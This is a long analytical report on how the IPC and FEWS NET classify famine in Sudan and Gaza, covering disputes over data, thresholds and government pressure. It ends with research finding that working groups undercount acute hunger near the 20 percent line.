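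In December 2024, Sudan's agriculture minister announced that the country was suspending its participation in the IPC. The minister accused the IPC of issuing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty and dignity, and said the IPC's next analysis lacked recent malnutrition data and did not account for a good harvest. The minister also doubted that the IPC could collect data in areas under RSF control. A day later, the Famine Review Committee reported famine in five areas.

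The complaint about data was partly true, but Reuters had found that the data were missing partly because of army roadblocks and official obstruction, as well as the fighting and a communications blackout. Old data are a reason to let surveyors in, and a good national harvest does little for people in a camp that food cannot reach.

### How the IPC publishes without a government

The Famine Review Committee normally passes its conclusions to the national government and to the working group, which can review them and adjust the final analysis. This gives officials several chances to delay. In Ethiopia in 2021, the IPC got around this by issuing the consensus as a "global product" with a note that the government had not endorsed it.

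In November 2024 the IPC adopted a rule that its experts must take over an analysis within two weeks if evidence points to famine and there are exceptional circumstances, such as interference or delay by a government. If this rule had been in force in February 2024, they could have taken over the Zamzam analysis months before August.

The Sudan analysis of May 2026 shows how the IPC publishes findings after a government has left the system. According to IPC's *Sudan* (2026), 25 experts did the analysis remotely between 25 March and 10 April. The Famine Review Committee checked their evidence and classifications. The IPC then published the results in its own name on 14 May, with a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the views of stakeholders in Sudan.

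When the IPC takes over an analysis, it still has no way to get surveyors through checkpoints, and it depends on surveys that someone has funded. *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (Center for Global Development, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned in Sudan for 2025 took place, and links the losses to both aid cuts and the difficulty of gathering data.

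### El Fasher, Kadugli and Dilling

In November 2025 the IPC reported famine, with reasonable evidence, in two besieged towns, El Fasher in North Darfur and Kadugli in South Kordofan. Conditions in a third besieged town, Dilling, were probably similar to those in Kadugli, but IPC's *Sudan* (2025) explains that analysts had too little data to classify it.

FEWS NET's *Sudan Food Security Outlook* (2025) described famine in Dilling as possible, while CARE's *Sudan IPC analysis* (2026) refers to "likely famine conditions" there. CARE's phrase resembles the IPC's old term "Famine Likely", but analysts had too little evidence from Dilling even for that classification. Despite this lack of evidence, the IPC (2025) named Dilling alongside the two towns in famine when it made recommendations on trapped civilians.

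In February 2026 the IPC issued an alert that child malnutrition had passed the 30 percent famine threshold in two more North Darfur localities, at 52.9 percent in Um Baru and 34 percent in Kernoi (*Famine threshold for acute malnutrition surpassed in two more North Darfur localities*, 2026). Such an alert is not a famine classification, because malnutrition is only one of the three tests.

By May, analysts classified no area of Sudan as being in famine. They put 19.5 million people in Phase 3 or above, 135,000 of them in Phase 5, and found 14 areas at risk of famine. Conditions in El Fasher and Kadugli had improved, but largely because starving people had left for places where they could get more food. CARE warned against treating the lack of a confirmed famine as progress.

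The analysts gave all 195 areas a current phase, but on very different evidence:

| Basis for the current phase | Areas |
|---|---|
| Earlier phase kept, because conditions seemed largely unchanged | 79 |
| Updated from evidence on the causes of hunger | 60 |
| New data on outcomes such as food consumption or malnutrition | 32 |
| Inferred from similar areas nearby | 24 |

Only about one area in six had new data on how hungry people were. Inferring an area's phase from its neighbours is reasonable if the areas are alike. In a war, though, surveyors may be unable to reach an area because it is worse off than the one next door, and Maxwell and Hailey warn that this inference can then put it in too low a phase.

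The analysts could make projections for only 56 of the areas, which have 8.3 million inhabitants. They expected 5.6 million of these people to be in Phase 3 or above between June and September, raising the share from 60 to 67 percent. The current figure of 19.5 million covers more areas, so the difference of about 14 million between the two totals does not show an improvement. The IPC printed a warning about this comparison, but anyone who copied only the totals into a spreadsheet would have left the warning out.

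### The October 2026 alert

The May projections assumed average or better rain and a good harvest. But by October, drought covered more than half of Sudan, and rain came too late to save most of the cereal crop. On 12 October, the IPC warned that the risk of famine was growing in Darfur and Kordofan.

allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), a UN News report, gives the evidence. In two camps for displaced people in Eastern Jebel Marra, South Darfur, surveyors found 38 and 30.8 percent of children acutely malnourished, and death rates were high. Thirteen of the 17 malnutrition surveys in Darfur since January had found critical levels. The Famine Review Committee described a catastrophe "already of historic proportions" but did not have enough survey data for a full analysis.

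Eastern Jebel Marra was not among the 14 areas listed as at risk in May. Analysts had made projections for only 56 of 195 areas, so a reader of the list could not tell whether they had examined a missing area and found no risk or had been unable to examine it.

### No famine, too little evidence, not assessed

A place without a famine label may be in any of three situations:

| Situation | What analysts have established | Example |
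|---|---|---|
| No famine | They had enough evidence to choose a phase, and it was below famine | Kadugli, May 2026 |
| Not enough evidence | They looked at the place but could not classify it | Dilling, September 2025 |
| Not assessed | They did not analyse it | Western Tigray, June 2021 |

The IPC's map key for Tigray had separate symbols for inadequate evidence and for areas not analysed. The two are easily confused, partly because a lack of evidence often leads analysts to leave an area out, as it did in western Tigray. Maxwell and Hailey add that some mapmakers leave inaccessible places grey, while others give them the phase of the neighbouring area, so readers can't see that data is missing.

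Suppose eight of a country's 20 districts are under siege, and the only famines are in four of those eight. If surveyors can enter only two of the besieged districts, chosen effectively at random, they will find one famine on average. If the armies then close those two districts as well, the map will show no famines because surveyors have lost access, even though hunger has not eased.

Diplomats could still use the figures from a finding that fell short of famine. Britain responded to the Tigray figures by making a joint call with 16 partner countries, according to a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament. But Ethiopian officials treated the unproven famine criteria as proof that people had enough to eat.

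When there is too little evidence to classify an area, agencies can ask for help only by describing what they fear. They did so for Dilling and again in the October alert, when donors had funded less than half of the year's appeal for Sudan. The low funding had many causes, and a famine label might not have raised it. Zamzam had the label and still received little food because of the war.

Places that nobody has assessed can drop out of the figures. In June 2021, UN agencies said the lack of reliable data on western Tigray was deeply worrying, but they had no estimate of hunger there to put in an appeal (WFP USA, *UN Agencies Concerned by Looming Famine in Northern Ethiopia*). The *2026 Global report on food crises* leaves out the whole of Ethiopia because it had no data for 2025 that met the required standard. The Eastleigh Voice's *Ethiopia excluded from global food crisis report despite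 ongoing humanitarian food needs* (2026) quotes reasons for such gaps, including trouble getting permission to collect or share data and a lack of money. FEWS NET, which does not need a working group's consensus, expected 15 to 16 million Ethiopians to need food aid by July 2026. The global total of 266 million for 2025 includes none of Ethiopia's hungry, and it is lower than the year before mainly because it covers fewer countries.

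## Gaza in 2024 and 2025: disputes over data and thresholds

By August 2025, after 22 months of war in the Gaza Strip, nobody had carried out a representative survey of child malnutrition there. Analysts used indirect evidence instead, such as counts of food lorries, telephone interviews, and arm measurements of children who came for screening. Three decisions between June 2024 and August 2025 depended on how analysts handled this evidence.

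The Gaza Strip has about 2.1 million people and five governorates. The two northern ones are North Gaza and Gaza Governorate, which contains Gaza City. Israel, at war with the armed group Hamas since October 2023, controls what enters the territory.

### June 2024: which food to count

In March 2024 the Famine Review Committee projected that famine would begin in the two northern governorates by the end of May. FEWS NET then examined April conditions and concluded that there was reasonable evidence that famine was already under way. The committee declined to endorse that finding.

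According to the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Review of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) IPC-Compatible Analysis* (2024), much of the disagreement was about how much food had reached the north. FEWS NET estimated it as

share of need met = (weight of food × calories per kilogram) / (people × calories needed per day × days)

FEWS NET counted 3,792 tonnes of aid in April and gave each kind of delivery a calorie value, from 1,250 kilocalories per kilogram for American airdropped meals to 3,900 for WFP airdrops. The total was about 11.1 billion kilocalories. The roughly 300,000 people in the north needed 18.9 billion, at 2,100 kilocalories each per day for 30 days. Aid covered 59 percent of need, up from 9 percent in February.

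FEWS NET left out 940 tonnes of flour, sugar and other ingredients that WFP had delivered to bakeries, and everything that traders and private contractors had brought in. The committee added them back:

| Food counted, April 2024 | Share of need met | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Aid without bakery supplies (FEWS NET) | 59% | about 1,240 |
| Aid with bakery supplies | 75% | about 1,600 |
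| The same, plus the low estimate of commercial and private food | 109% | about 2,300 |
| The same, plus the high estimate of commercial and private food | 157% | more than 3,000 |

The high estimate of commercial food is two-thirds heavier than the low one but has well over twice the calories, so it must also assume more calories per kilogram. Nobody had recorded the exact contents of many lorries.

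FEWS NET left this food out because bakeries and traders sold it and most people in the north had lost their incomes. The committee accepted that the poorest might be able to get little except aid, but thought at least some people could probably buy the rest, since the bread was heavily subsidised and its price seemed to be falling. It wanted FEWS NET to count all the food first and then test different assumptions about who could get it.

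That would have been a better method, but it might not have settled the classification. The famine threshold for food depends on the worst-off fifth of households, while the calculation gives an average. If the poorest 60,000 people could buy nothing, they had about 1,240 kilocalories a day at best, however much their neighbours bought. FEWS NET's assumption may therefore have been right for the households that determine the classification, even if it was wrong for the north as a whole. Nobody could check, because the latest food surveys were two months old, from a time when far less aid was arriving.

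FEWS NET based its estimates of malnutrition and deaths partly on its estimate of food. The committee thought malnutrition might have passed the famine threshold, but it rejected the estimate of deaths, which drew on Somalia's experience. Before the 2011 famine, Somali children had been malnourished for longer than children in Gaza, and fewer had been vaccinated. Many Somali families had also walked long distances to reach help.

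The committee could not tell whether northern Gaza had passed the famine thresholds in April. It attributed this more to a lack of evidence than to any flaw in FEWS NET's work, and urged governments to act without waiting for a famine label. Three weeks later, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2024) reported a high risk of famine across the Strip, with the whole territory in Phase 4 and more than 495,000 people in Phase 5.

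### December 2024: an alert withdrawn

In October 2024 the Israeli army began a large operation in North Gaza that cut off nearly all food. On 23 December FEWS NET warned that North Gaza had very probably passed the famine thresholds for food and malnutrition. According to Israel Hayom (2024), FEWS NET expected deaths to pass the third threshold between January and March if the blockade continued.

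The next day Jack Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, publicly called the alert irresponsible and its data "outdated and inaccurate". FEWS NET took the alert down within hours, Jewish Insider (2024) reported. US officials later confirmed that the government had asked for the retraction, according to Knickmeyer (2024).

Lew's factual objection was that FEWS NET had overestimated the population of North Gaza. FEWS NET had assumed that 65,000 to 75,000 people remained, while Lew put the number at 7,000 to 15,000, Middle East Eye reported. The objection was reasonable, because people were leaving quickly. FEWS NET had estimated the population at 75,000 to 95,000 for early November in *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* (2024).

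But FEWS NET had written in the alert that its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 people remained, according to PBS News. This is possible because the famine thresholds are rates. Two deaths per 10,000 people a day means 2 deaths a day among 10,000 people and 15 among 75,000, which matches the range of 2 to 15 a day in Al Jazeera's *Retraction of US-backed Gaza famine report draws anger, scrutiny* (2024). With a smaller population, far fewer people might die and much less food would be needed. There would also be more food for each person who stayed, though under a near-total blockade there was little to share.

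Whether the US government should have asked for the retraction is a separate question. USAID, which funded FEWS NET, told the Associated Press that it had reviewed the alert before publication, pointed out discrepancies in the population figures, and asked FEWS NET to explain how they affected the forecast. PBS News reported USAID's complaint that FEWS NET published the alert without resolving these concerns. Any competent reviewer might have made the same comments, and FEWS NET should probably have been clearer about the uncertainty.

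Asking FEWS NET to remove the alert was different because USAID paid for the work, which left FEWS NET in a poor position to refuse. Lew also had a stake in the matter. He had written in the same statement that the US had worked closely with Israel and the UN to improve access to North Gaza, and an alert about famine there implied that this work had failed. Kenneth Roth, a human rights expert, told Common Dreams that the purpose of such a body was to make assessments "untainted by political considerations".

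If the population figure was the problem, FEWS NET could have corrected it and left the alert online. Withdrawing the alert also removed the evidence on food and malnutrition, so readers could no longer judge how much the population figure mattered. The forecast was never tested, because a ceasefire began on 19 January 2025 and more food came in. FEWS NET closed in early 2025, when the US government froze foreign aid.

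### August 2025: famine in one governorate and no label next door

The ceasefire ended on 18 March 2025. No food entered the Strip between 2 March and 19 May, and too little entered over the next two months. On 22 August the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) reported famine, with reasonable evidence, in Gaza Governorate and projected that it would spread to Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis by the end of September.

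| Governorate | Households in Phase 5 | Children malnourished by arm measurement | Result for 1 July to 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Gaza | 40% | No usable data | Not classified |
| Gaza | 30% | Above 15% | Famine |
| Deir al-Balah | 25% | 9% | Phase 4 |
| Khan Younis | 20% | Below 15% | Phase 4 |

Of the four governorates analysed, North Gaza had the largest estimated share of households in Phase 5 and was the only one not assigned a phase. The committee judged conditions there "similar or worse" than in Gaza Governorate. But the telephone survey had reached only 94 households, and there were no usable measurements of children. The analysts excluded the fifth governorate, Rafah, because most of its people had left.

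### Two ways to measure a malnourished child

Health workers usually measure acute malnutrition by comparing a child's weight with that of healthy children of the same height. A child more than two standard deviations below the norm is acutely malnourished. The other method requires only a tape measure. A child aged between six months and five years is acutely malnourished if their upper arm measures less than 125 millimetres around.

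Weight-for-height and arm circumference measurements identify partly different children as acutely malnourished, so the IPC sets the famine threshold at 30 percent for the first and 15 percent for the second. Its manual allows analysts to use arm measurements only when they have no weight-for-height data, and they had none throughout the war in Gaza.

The manual also treats the two thresholds differently. A malnutrition rate above 15 percent by arm measurement can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5. Analysts have to choose between them based on the causes of malnutrition and local knowledge of how the two measures relate. In Gaza Governorate, the committee found that the rate by arm measurement had passed 15 percent in July and was doubling about every four weeks. It chose Phase 5 because food, water and health care were all failing too.

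### Was 15 percent the right threshold?

Israel's foreign ministry said that the IPC had cut its threshold from 30 percent to 15 "for this report only", according to JURIST's *Famine confirmed in Gaza, sparking renewed calls for ceasefire and humanitarian access* (2025). This was false, because the IPC had adopted the 15 percent threshold, which applies to arm-circumference measurements, in 2019 and used it for famine findings in South Sudan in 2020 and Sudan in 2024. The Jewish Chronicle quotes the IPC's earlier explanation of this to critics who had made the same charge about a July alert. Alex de Waal, a famine specialist who has criticised the IPC's reliance on death rates, told the BBC that "the process and thresholds have NOT changed".

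Israel made a stronger argument in September in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the body that coordinates the entry of aid. The paper argued that the threshold of 15 percent malnutrition by arm circumference is much easier to reach than the threshold of 30 percent by weight for height. It cited a comparison of 882 surveys by Leidman and colleagues, which the committee had used, and counted 95 surveys above the arm threshold but only 15 above the other.

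That count is less damaging than it looks, since a malnutrition rate above 15 percent by arm measurement can also mean Phase 4. But it shows how much depends on the analysts' judgement once a place has passed the threshold. The committee's report was unclear on this point. Its main text explained that 15 percent does not separate Phase 4 from Phase 5 (famine), while an annex listed 15 percent as the standard threshold for famine.

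The other argument was about how the two measures relate locally. The committee had no suitable survey from Gaza, so it used nine from elsewhere in the Middle East. In those surveys, malnutrition measured by weight for height was typically 1.9 times as common as malnutrition measured by arm circumference, so 30 percent by weight for height is equivalent to about 16 percent by arm circumference. Israel calculated a ratio of about 1.3 from the surveys in Jordan and Yemen, which would put the arm circumference threshold near 23 percent.

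Neither ratio is reliable. The median malnutrition rates in those nine surveys were only about 2 percent by weight for height and 1 percent by arm circumference, and a ratio calculated at such low levels may not hold when the rates are ten times higher. Israel's own examples from Yemen show how much the ratio can vary. In two districts, the rate by arm circumference was about 26 percent, but the rate by weight for height was 7.6 percent in one and 33.2 percent in the other. Two of the specialists who compared the 882 surveys had warned in an earlier paper against converting one measure into the other at all.

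The IPC Famine Review Committee defended its choice of the 15 percent threshold in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). It had used that threshold in Gaza since March 2024, and four of its five reviews there had not put malnutrition in Phase 5. This record answers the charge that it chose the threshold to reach a famine classification, but it is not evidence that 15 percent was right for Gaza.

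### Who was measured, and which data counted

The arm measurements came mostly from clinics, vaccination drives and feeding programmes. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected that parents are more likely to bring in a sick child, which would make the measured malnutrition rate too high. The committee agreed this was possible but thought the data were more likely to understate malnutrition. Screeners usually left out children already in treatment, and many of the children they measured were getting extra food. Both biases are plausible, and nobody can tell which was larger without a random sample.

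Each side blamed the other for the lack of a survey. Israeli officials said that the IPC had never asked to bring in staff for one, and that health workers could have measured a representative sample during polio campaigns that reached nearly every child. The committee replied that it had repeatedly called for surveys, and that aid groups were preparing one during the early 2025 ceasefire when fighting resumed. De Waal told the BBC that Israel "won't permit humanitarian data collection and then complains" about the quality. Israel still has a good point about the polio campaigns.

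A more avoidable problem with the July figures was that the table in the committee's annex did not match its charts. By Israel's account, the IPC admitted on 30 August that the committee had used a larger, unpublished dataset received on 12 August. Israel pointed to a published set of more than 15,700 July screenings, in which the average rate was 12.2 percent, below the threshold, and said that the rate had not risen during the month.

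The monthly average does not disprove the committee's finding. If the rate was doubling every four weeks and each half of July had the same number of screenings, an average of 12.2 percent would mean about 10 percent in the first half and 14.5 percent in the second, just under the threshold. The main disagreement is about whether the rate rose. The committee sorted screenings by the date of measurement, and Israel accused it of using a dataset with changed dates for the largest group. The committee later reviewed the data and stood by its result, describing the differences between datasets as minor.

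Figures for August are further apart. UNICEF Ireland's *Devastating rate of child malnutrition in Gaza in August surpasses July record* (2025) puts child malnutrition in Gaza City at one in five. *Updated Gaza data shows famine claims likely inflated by UN-backed monitor*, an article on the advocacy site Human Rights Voices, gives 11.8 percent for Gaza Governorate, based on later data. The gap is substantial, and outsiders cannot resolve it without the individual records.

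The two food surveys had a similar problem. One found very severe hunger in 36 percent of households in Gaza Governorate, and Israel noted that the other found 12 percent. The threshold is 20 percent, so only the first result met it. The samples, 504 and 350 households, were too large for chance to explain the difference. The committee relied mainly on the first survey because it covered more indicators and had run since late 2023. It also advised checking whether the organisations had translated the hunger questions into Arabic the same way.

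### The missing deaths

Israel's strongest objection was that reported deaths were far below the famine threshold of 2 per 10,000 people per day. Gaza Governorate had about 945,000 people, or about 45 percent of the Strip's population, so the threshold there was about 189 deaths a day. In mid-August, Gaza's health ministry was reporting six deaths a day from malnutrition in the whole Strip.

The IPC Famine Review Committee acknowledged in its report that it had no direct evidence on these deaths and had inferred that they passed the threshold. The ministry mainly counted deaths in hospitals, but many people died at home. Doctors might also record only an injury when hunger, too, had stopped a patient from recovering. An earlier household survey found about twice as many deaths from all causes as the ministry had reported.

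These are good reasons to think the true number was well above six, but they do not show that it was about thirty times higher. The rules for "reasonable evidence" allowed the committee to make a judgement about deaths, but that judgement was the weakest part of its case.

A year earlier, the committee had rejected FEWS NET's inference about deaths, but the rest of the evidence was different then. In April 2024 the food surveys were old and more aid was arriving. In July 2025 the committee had current surveys, a rising malnutrition rate in its own data, and a rapid increase in reported deaths. It relied on the July measurements to support its inference about deaths, so someone who doubts those measurements has reason to doubt the inference too.

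### A demand for retraction, then a ceasefire

On 27 August 2025 Israel asked the IPC to retract its famine finding (Reuters, 2025). Israel also said it would ask the IPC's donors, including Britain, Germany, the EU and Canada, to stop funding the IPC, according to Jewish News' *Israel demands retraction of ‘fraudulent’ Gaza famine report* (2025). The IPC did not retract the finding. It had several funders, while FEWS NET had depended on funding from the government that wanted its alert removed.

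A new ceasefire began in October, and on 19 December FAO, UNICEF, WFP and WHO (2025) announced that no part of Gaza was still in famine. More than three-quarters of the population still faced acute hunger, according to UN News' *Gaza famine pushed back, but millions still face hunger and malnutrition* (2025). A 2026 analysis listed by the Food Security Portal puts the whole Strip in Phase 3 and forecasts severe food shortages for 1.4 million people until the end of the year.

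The committee describes a cycle in which Israel restricts supplies, hunger rises, the IPC issues a warning, and Israel lets in more food until attention fades. The timing of deliveries partly fits:

| Decision | What happened to food and access |
|---|---|
| Famine projected, March 2024 | Aid to the north rose in March and April |
| Famine not endorsed, June 2024 | A surge in aid that began in May lasted until August, then deliveries fell later in the year |
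| Alert withdrawn, December 2024 | More food came in during the ceasefire from January, then none from 2 March |
| Famine found, August 2025 | Supplies had begun to rise before publication, and access improved after the October ceasefire |

CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* (2025) gives the dates for the 2024 surge and later decline. Military plans and ceasefire talks also affected deliveries, so the table cannot show how much any warning changed them. The June refusal did not stop the surge, and by August 2024 FEWS NET (2024) no longer considered famine the most likely outcome.

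Israel cites the committee's March 2024 projection of deaths as a failed forecast. The committee answers that a projection has worked if it leads people to prevent what it describes. That argument could excuse any wrong forecast, but in this case food deliveries did rise sharply within weeks.

### Which disputes could a rule have settled?

Resolving the dispute over who could withdraw the December alert required no data. A rule could have allowed only FEWS NET's analysts or an independent panel to retract a finding, and required them to publish any objection from the funder alongside the finding. Lew could still have challenged the population figure, and FEWS NET could have responded by publishing results for both a high and a low estimate.

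Rules could also have prevented the arguments over the July data. The committee could have set a cutoff date for data, published the exact dataset it used with names removed, and said in advance which food survey it would use if two conflicted. Critics might still have disputed the finding, but everyone would have used the same data.

Fixed rules could settle only part of the disputes over calories in 2024 and the arm-measurement threshold in 2025. Analysts could have agreed to count all food entering the north, which would have ended the argument about bakeries without showing what the poorest could afford. The 15 percent threshold was already a fixed rule, so the claim that the IPC had invented a new standard was false. But analysts still had to use judgement to choose between Phases 4 and 5, and the rule required them to use a local relationship that nobody had measured in Gaza during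 the war.

Only a survey of randomly sampled households, not a rule, could have shown how many people had died and whether the screened children were typical. Surveyors needed permission to travel and enough safety to visit those households.

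## The 20 percent line: evidence that analysts undercount hunger

Most IPC classifications get less scrutiny than those for Gaza. Working groups classify more than a thousand areas a year, mostly without a public dispute. For many of these areas, the most important decision is whether at least 20 percent of people are in Phase 3 or above. Donors have long suspected the groups of leaning towards higher numbers because they bring in more money.

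The IPC approached a group of American researchers in 2021 about checking its accuracy, and commissioned a study the next year. Hope Michelson, Erin Lentz, Kathy Baylis and Chungmann Kim published the main results in *Nature Food* in 2025, as *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*. Their conclusion clears the IPC's analysis groups of inflating need overall, but it also means that the groups' figures are too low.

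Michelson and colleagues first held 21 interviews with IPC staff, analysts and people at donor and partner organisations. Many worried that the working groups regularly inflate the number of people in crisis by a large margin. One donor pointed out that members have an incentive to inflate it, and a former working group member thought the phases were generally right but the population figures were probably too high. Some feared that officials or aid agencies could push up the figures for places where they had an interest. Nobody complained that the groups were too cautious about Phases 3 and 4.

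### The bunching test

If working groups inflated their figures to attract money, many areas would be rated at or just above 20 percent, while reluctance to call a crisis would put many just below it. True levels of hunger should not cluster on either side, because the 20 percent line is only administrative.

Economists call a cluster of cases on one side of a threshold "bunching". They have used it to study taxpayers, whose incomes can cluster just below the point where a higher tax rate begins. Applied to the IPC, the test has four steps:

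1. Count how many areas the groups put at 0 percent in Phase 3 or above, how many at 5 percent, and so on. The researchers used 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, in which the groups had mostly rounded to the nearest 5 percent.
2. Fit a smooth curve to those counts. The main version was a fourth-degree polynomial, in which the expected number of areas at a share *x* is *a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³ + *ex*⁴. Such a curve can rise and fall but cannot follow a spike in a single bin.
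3. Leave out bins near the threshold while fitting, since a spike there would pull the curve up towards itself. The researchers left out the 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent bins one at a time and averaged the results.
4. Subtract the expected number of areas in each bin from the actual number.

| Share of people in Phase 3 or above | Phase of the area | Number of areas compared with the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
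| 15% | 2 | 46% more |
| 20% | 3 or higher | 3% fewer |
| 25% | 3 or higher | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 3 or higher | 19% fewer |

The number of areas missing from the three upper bins roughly equals the surplus at 15 percent, as one would expect if groups had moved areas down. The pattern is clear in Lebanon and Madagascar, among other countries, and it holds when the researchers use polynomials of other degrees.

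The smallest gap is at 20 percent, which is odd because areas there need the smallest reduction to fall below the line. That 3 percent gap could be due to chance. Or some groups may be raising estimates to 20 percent to get areas into Phase 3, which would partly close the gap. The test measures only the net effect, so it cannot rule out inflated estimates in particular places.

Rounding may explain some of the surplus. A group that estimates 18 percent of people are in Phase 3 or above should round to 20, which classifies the area as in crisis even though the estimate is below 20 percent. Some groups may prefer to write 15. But many unrounded figures still fell between 17 and 19 percent, so rounding is not the whole explanation.

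The 46 percent means that for every 100 areas the curve predicts at 15 percent, there are 146. The surplus is therefore 46 out of 146, or about 32 percent of the areas in that bin. Michelson and colleagues write in their manuscript that 46 percent of all Phase 2 locations probably belong in Phase 3 or above, but that does not follow from this result.

The researchers also estimated how many people the groups had missed in this way. An average area in the 15 percent bin has about 380,000 people, so putting it there instead of at 25 percent leaves 38,000 people out of the count. Across all the missing areas, the total is 16.3 million people, or 5.9 percent of those in Phase 3 or above in areas between 15 and 30 percent.

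### Comparing the estimates with the surveys

For 1,849 of the assessments, from 15 countries between 2020 and 2022, the researchers also had the survey results that the groups used. Most groups had three to five indicators, and the IPC's cut-offs turn each one into a share of people in Phase 3 or above. The researchers took a simple average of these shares and compared it with the group's estimate.

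Three rounds of analysis from the study's supplement show how this works. The figures are averages across the areas in each country.

| Share of people in Phase 3 or above | Afghanistan, March 2021 | DR Congo, September 2021 | Yemen, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score (quality of diet) | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| Dietary diversity score (food groups eaten) | 33% | 47% | 24% |
| Household hunger scale (going without food) | 31% | 41% | 34% |
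| Reduced coping strategies index (such as skipping meals) | 15% | 18% | 38% |
| Livelihood coping strategies (such as selling livestock) | 52% | 47% | 61% |
| Average of the five | 42% | 43% | 41% |
| Working group's estimate | 34% | 26% | 50% |

The averages are almost identical, but the groups' estimates range from 26 to 50 percent. In almost all countries, more estimates fell below the average than above it, and in some areas the group's figure was 40 percentage points lower. Yemen is one of the few exceptions where the group's estimate was above the average.

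Across all 1,849 assessments, the working groups classified 226.9 million people in Phase 3 or above, while averaging the indicators gives 293.1 million. The difference is 66.2 million, or 22.6 percent of the higher figure, which the researchers describe as missing one hungry person in five. In an earlier version, *Global Population of Acutely Hungry is Underestimated by ¼*, Lentz, Michelson and Baylis said one in four.

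These totals count many people more than once. Afghanistan appears four times, for a combined 170 million people, about four times the number assessed in a single round. So 66.2 million is not the number of people overlooked at any one time, and the proportion is more meaningful than the total.

The researchers also tried using only the worst indicator for each area, reasoning that people have a right to food, so anyone who is short of it by any measure should count. That gives 488.2 million people, 115 percent more than the groups' figure. This is best treated as a ceiling, because the highest of several imperfect measures will usually be too high, even if each is right on average.

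Caution at the 20 percent line explains little of the 66.2 million. If the groups also missed 5.9 percent of people near the line in this smaller sample, that is about 4.3 million people, or 6.5 percent of the shortfall. The bunching test can't detect the rest. It could include an area where the indicators imply 60 percent and the group estimated 45 percent, which stays in Phase 3 either way. Even donors who ignored the phase and paid per hungry person would be using numbers that may be too low.

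### Why the groups might estimate low

The clearest pattern appears when the indicators conflict. Michelson and colleagues measured conflict as the gap between the highest and lowest indicators, which was 62 percentage points in Afghanistan in March 2021. Where the gap was wider, groups below the average fell further below it, while groups above the average moved closer to it. Uncertainty therefore mostly pushed the estimates down, whereas ordinary confusion would have made the errors larger in both directions.

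In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Baylis said analysts worry that people will accuse them of exaggerating, so "when in doubt, they undercount". They may also fear crying wolf if they expect conditions to get worse later. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not sit in on the analysts' meetings, and nobody they interviewed described undercounting.

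If Baylis is right, donors' suspicion could reduce the figures twice. Suppose 100,000 people in a district are in crisis and the working group reports 77,000, in line with the overall shortfall. A donor who assumes the group has padded its figure and takes off a fifth will plan for about 62,000.

The researchers suggest that scarce funding may also hold the numbers down, which would be covert rationing, and that more generous funding might reduce the undercount. But they did not compare estimates made under larger and smaller budgets, so this remains a guess. The bunching test shows that the threshold affects what the groups conclude, but not that a shortage of money is the reason.

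The researchers could also rule out the possibility that groups gave less weight to data showing more hunger because it was less reliable. A single survey usually collects all the indicators for an area, and they all get the same reliability grade, so the grades give a group no reason to prefer one indicator to another.

### Is the average any closer to the truth?

Nobody can observe the true number of people in Phase 3 or above, so the commissioned study could only compare one estimate with another. EDGE Lab (2024), Baylis's research group, acknowledges in its summary of the study that there is no true measure of accuracy. The average of the indicators is also an estimate, and it depends on where the IPC has set the cut-offs.

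The food consumption score often gives high estimates. Without it, the average for Afghanistan in March 2021 falls from 42 to 33 percent, and the group's estimate of 34 no longer looks low. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo the average falls only to 38 percent, still far above the group's 26. The researchers dropped each indicator in turn across the whole sample, and their conclusion held. But that check would not catch two indicators that were both too high. *Inside the black box*, a companion paper on the same 1,849 assessments, shows that the food consumption score and the measure of livelihood coping both tend to exceed the groups' estimates.

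A separate set of surveys gives more reason for doubt. In the Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* (2026), Brendan Rice and Rob Vos matched FAO's household surveys with the IPC phase of each area. By the food consumption score, 33 percent of people in Phase 1 areas lacked an adequate diet, compared with 35 percent in Phase 2, 42 percent in Phase 3 and 59 percent in Phase 4. Either the IPC overlooks many hungry people in its safest areas, or the score includes many people who are not in crisis. If it overcounts, the average is too high and the undercount is smaller than one in five.

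*Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems* (Rose and Collins, 2025), a check for the World Food Programme, reached a similar result to the original study. It compared IPC figures with the agency's own method, which classifies each household by a fixed formula. Over 1,044 areas in 11 countries, the formula gave a share in crisis about 14 percentage points higher than the IPC figures. In seven of the eight countries covered by both this check and the commissioned study, both found that the working groups' figures differed from the calculated ones in the same direction. The formula shares three indicators with the commissioned study, so any cut-off that is too strict would affect both comparisons. But the check does show that the result does not depend on one particular way of averaging.

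### What analysts know that surveys miss

Analysts have good reasons to depart from an average, and the IPC trains them not to rely on one. In Tete, Mozambique, an average would have left out what the group knew about the local diet.

*Inside the black box* gives some idea of how much room the groups have for such judgements. Only 56 of the 1,849 classifications, or 3 percent, fell outside the range of phases that the indicators allowed, but the rules leave the groups wide discretion. In areas with all five indicators where the group settled on 30 percent, the indicators ranged on average from 20 to 67 percent. The indicators and the country together left more than a third of the variation in the groups' estimates unexplained. Local knowledge, political pressure or a persuasive group member may account for the remainder.

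The weight that groups gave each indicator also changed from one meeting to the next within the same country. Lasting facts, such as what people normally eat, don't easily explain this, because they should lead a group to discount the same indicator every time. News of a good harvest or a reopened road could explain it. But local knowledge should raise some estimates as well as lower others. It would lower most of them only if the cut-offs were generally too strict or analysts were generally cautious. Michelson and her co-authors suggest that groups should explain any estimate that differs widely from their indicators, which would help outsiders judge which of these reasons applied.

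Expected aid is another legitimate reason for a lower figure. A survey already reflects the food aid people were eating at the time, so only aid that arrived or changed afterwards could justify a lower estimate of current hunger. The researchers had enough data to test this only in Afghanistan, with 180 assessments. Areas with more aid had slightly lower estimates relative to the average, but the link was weak and could be due to chance. Aid could still matter more in the countries they could not test.

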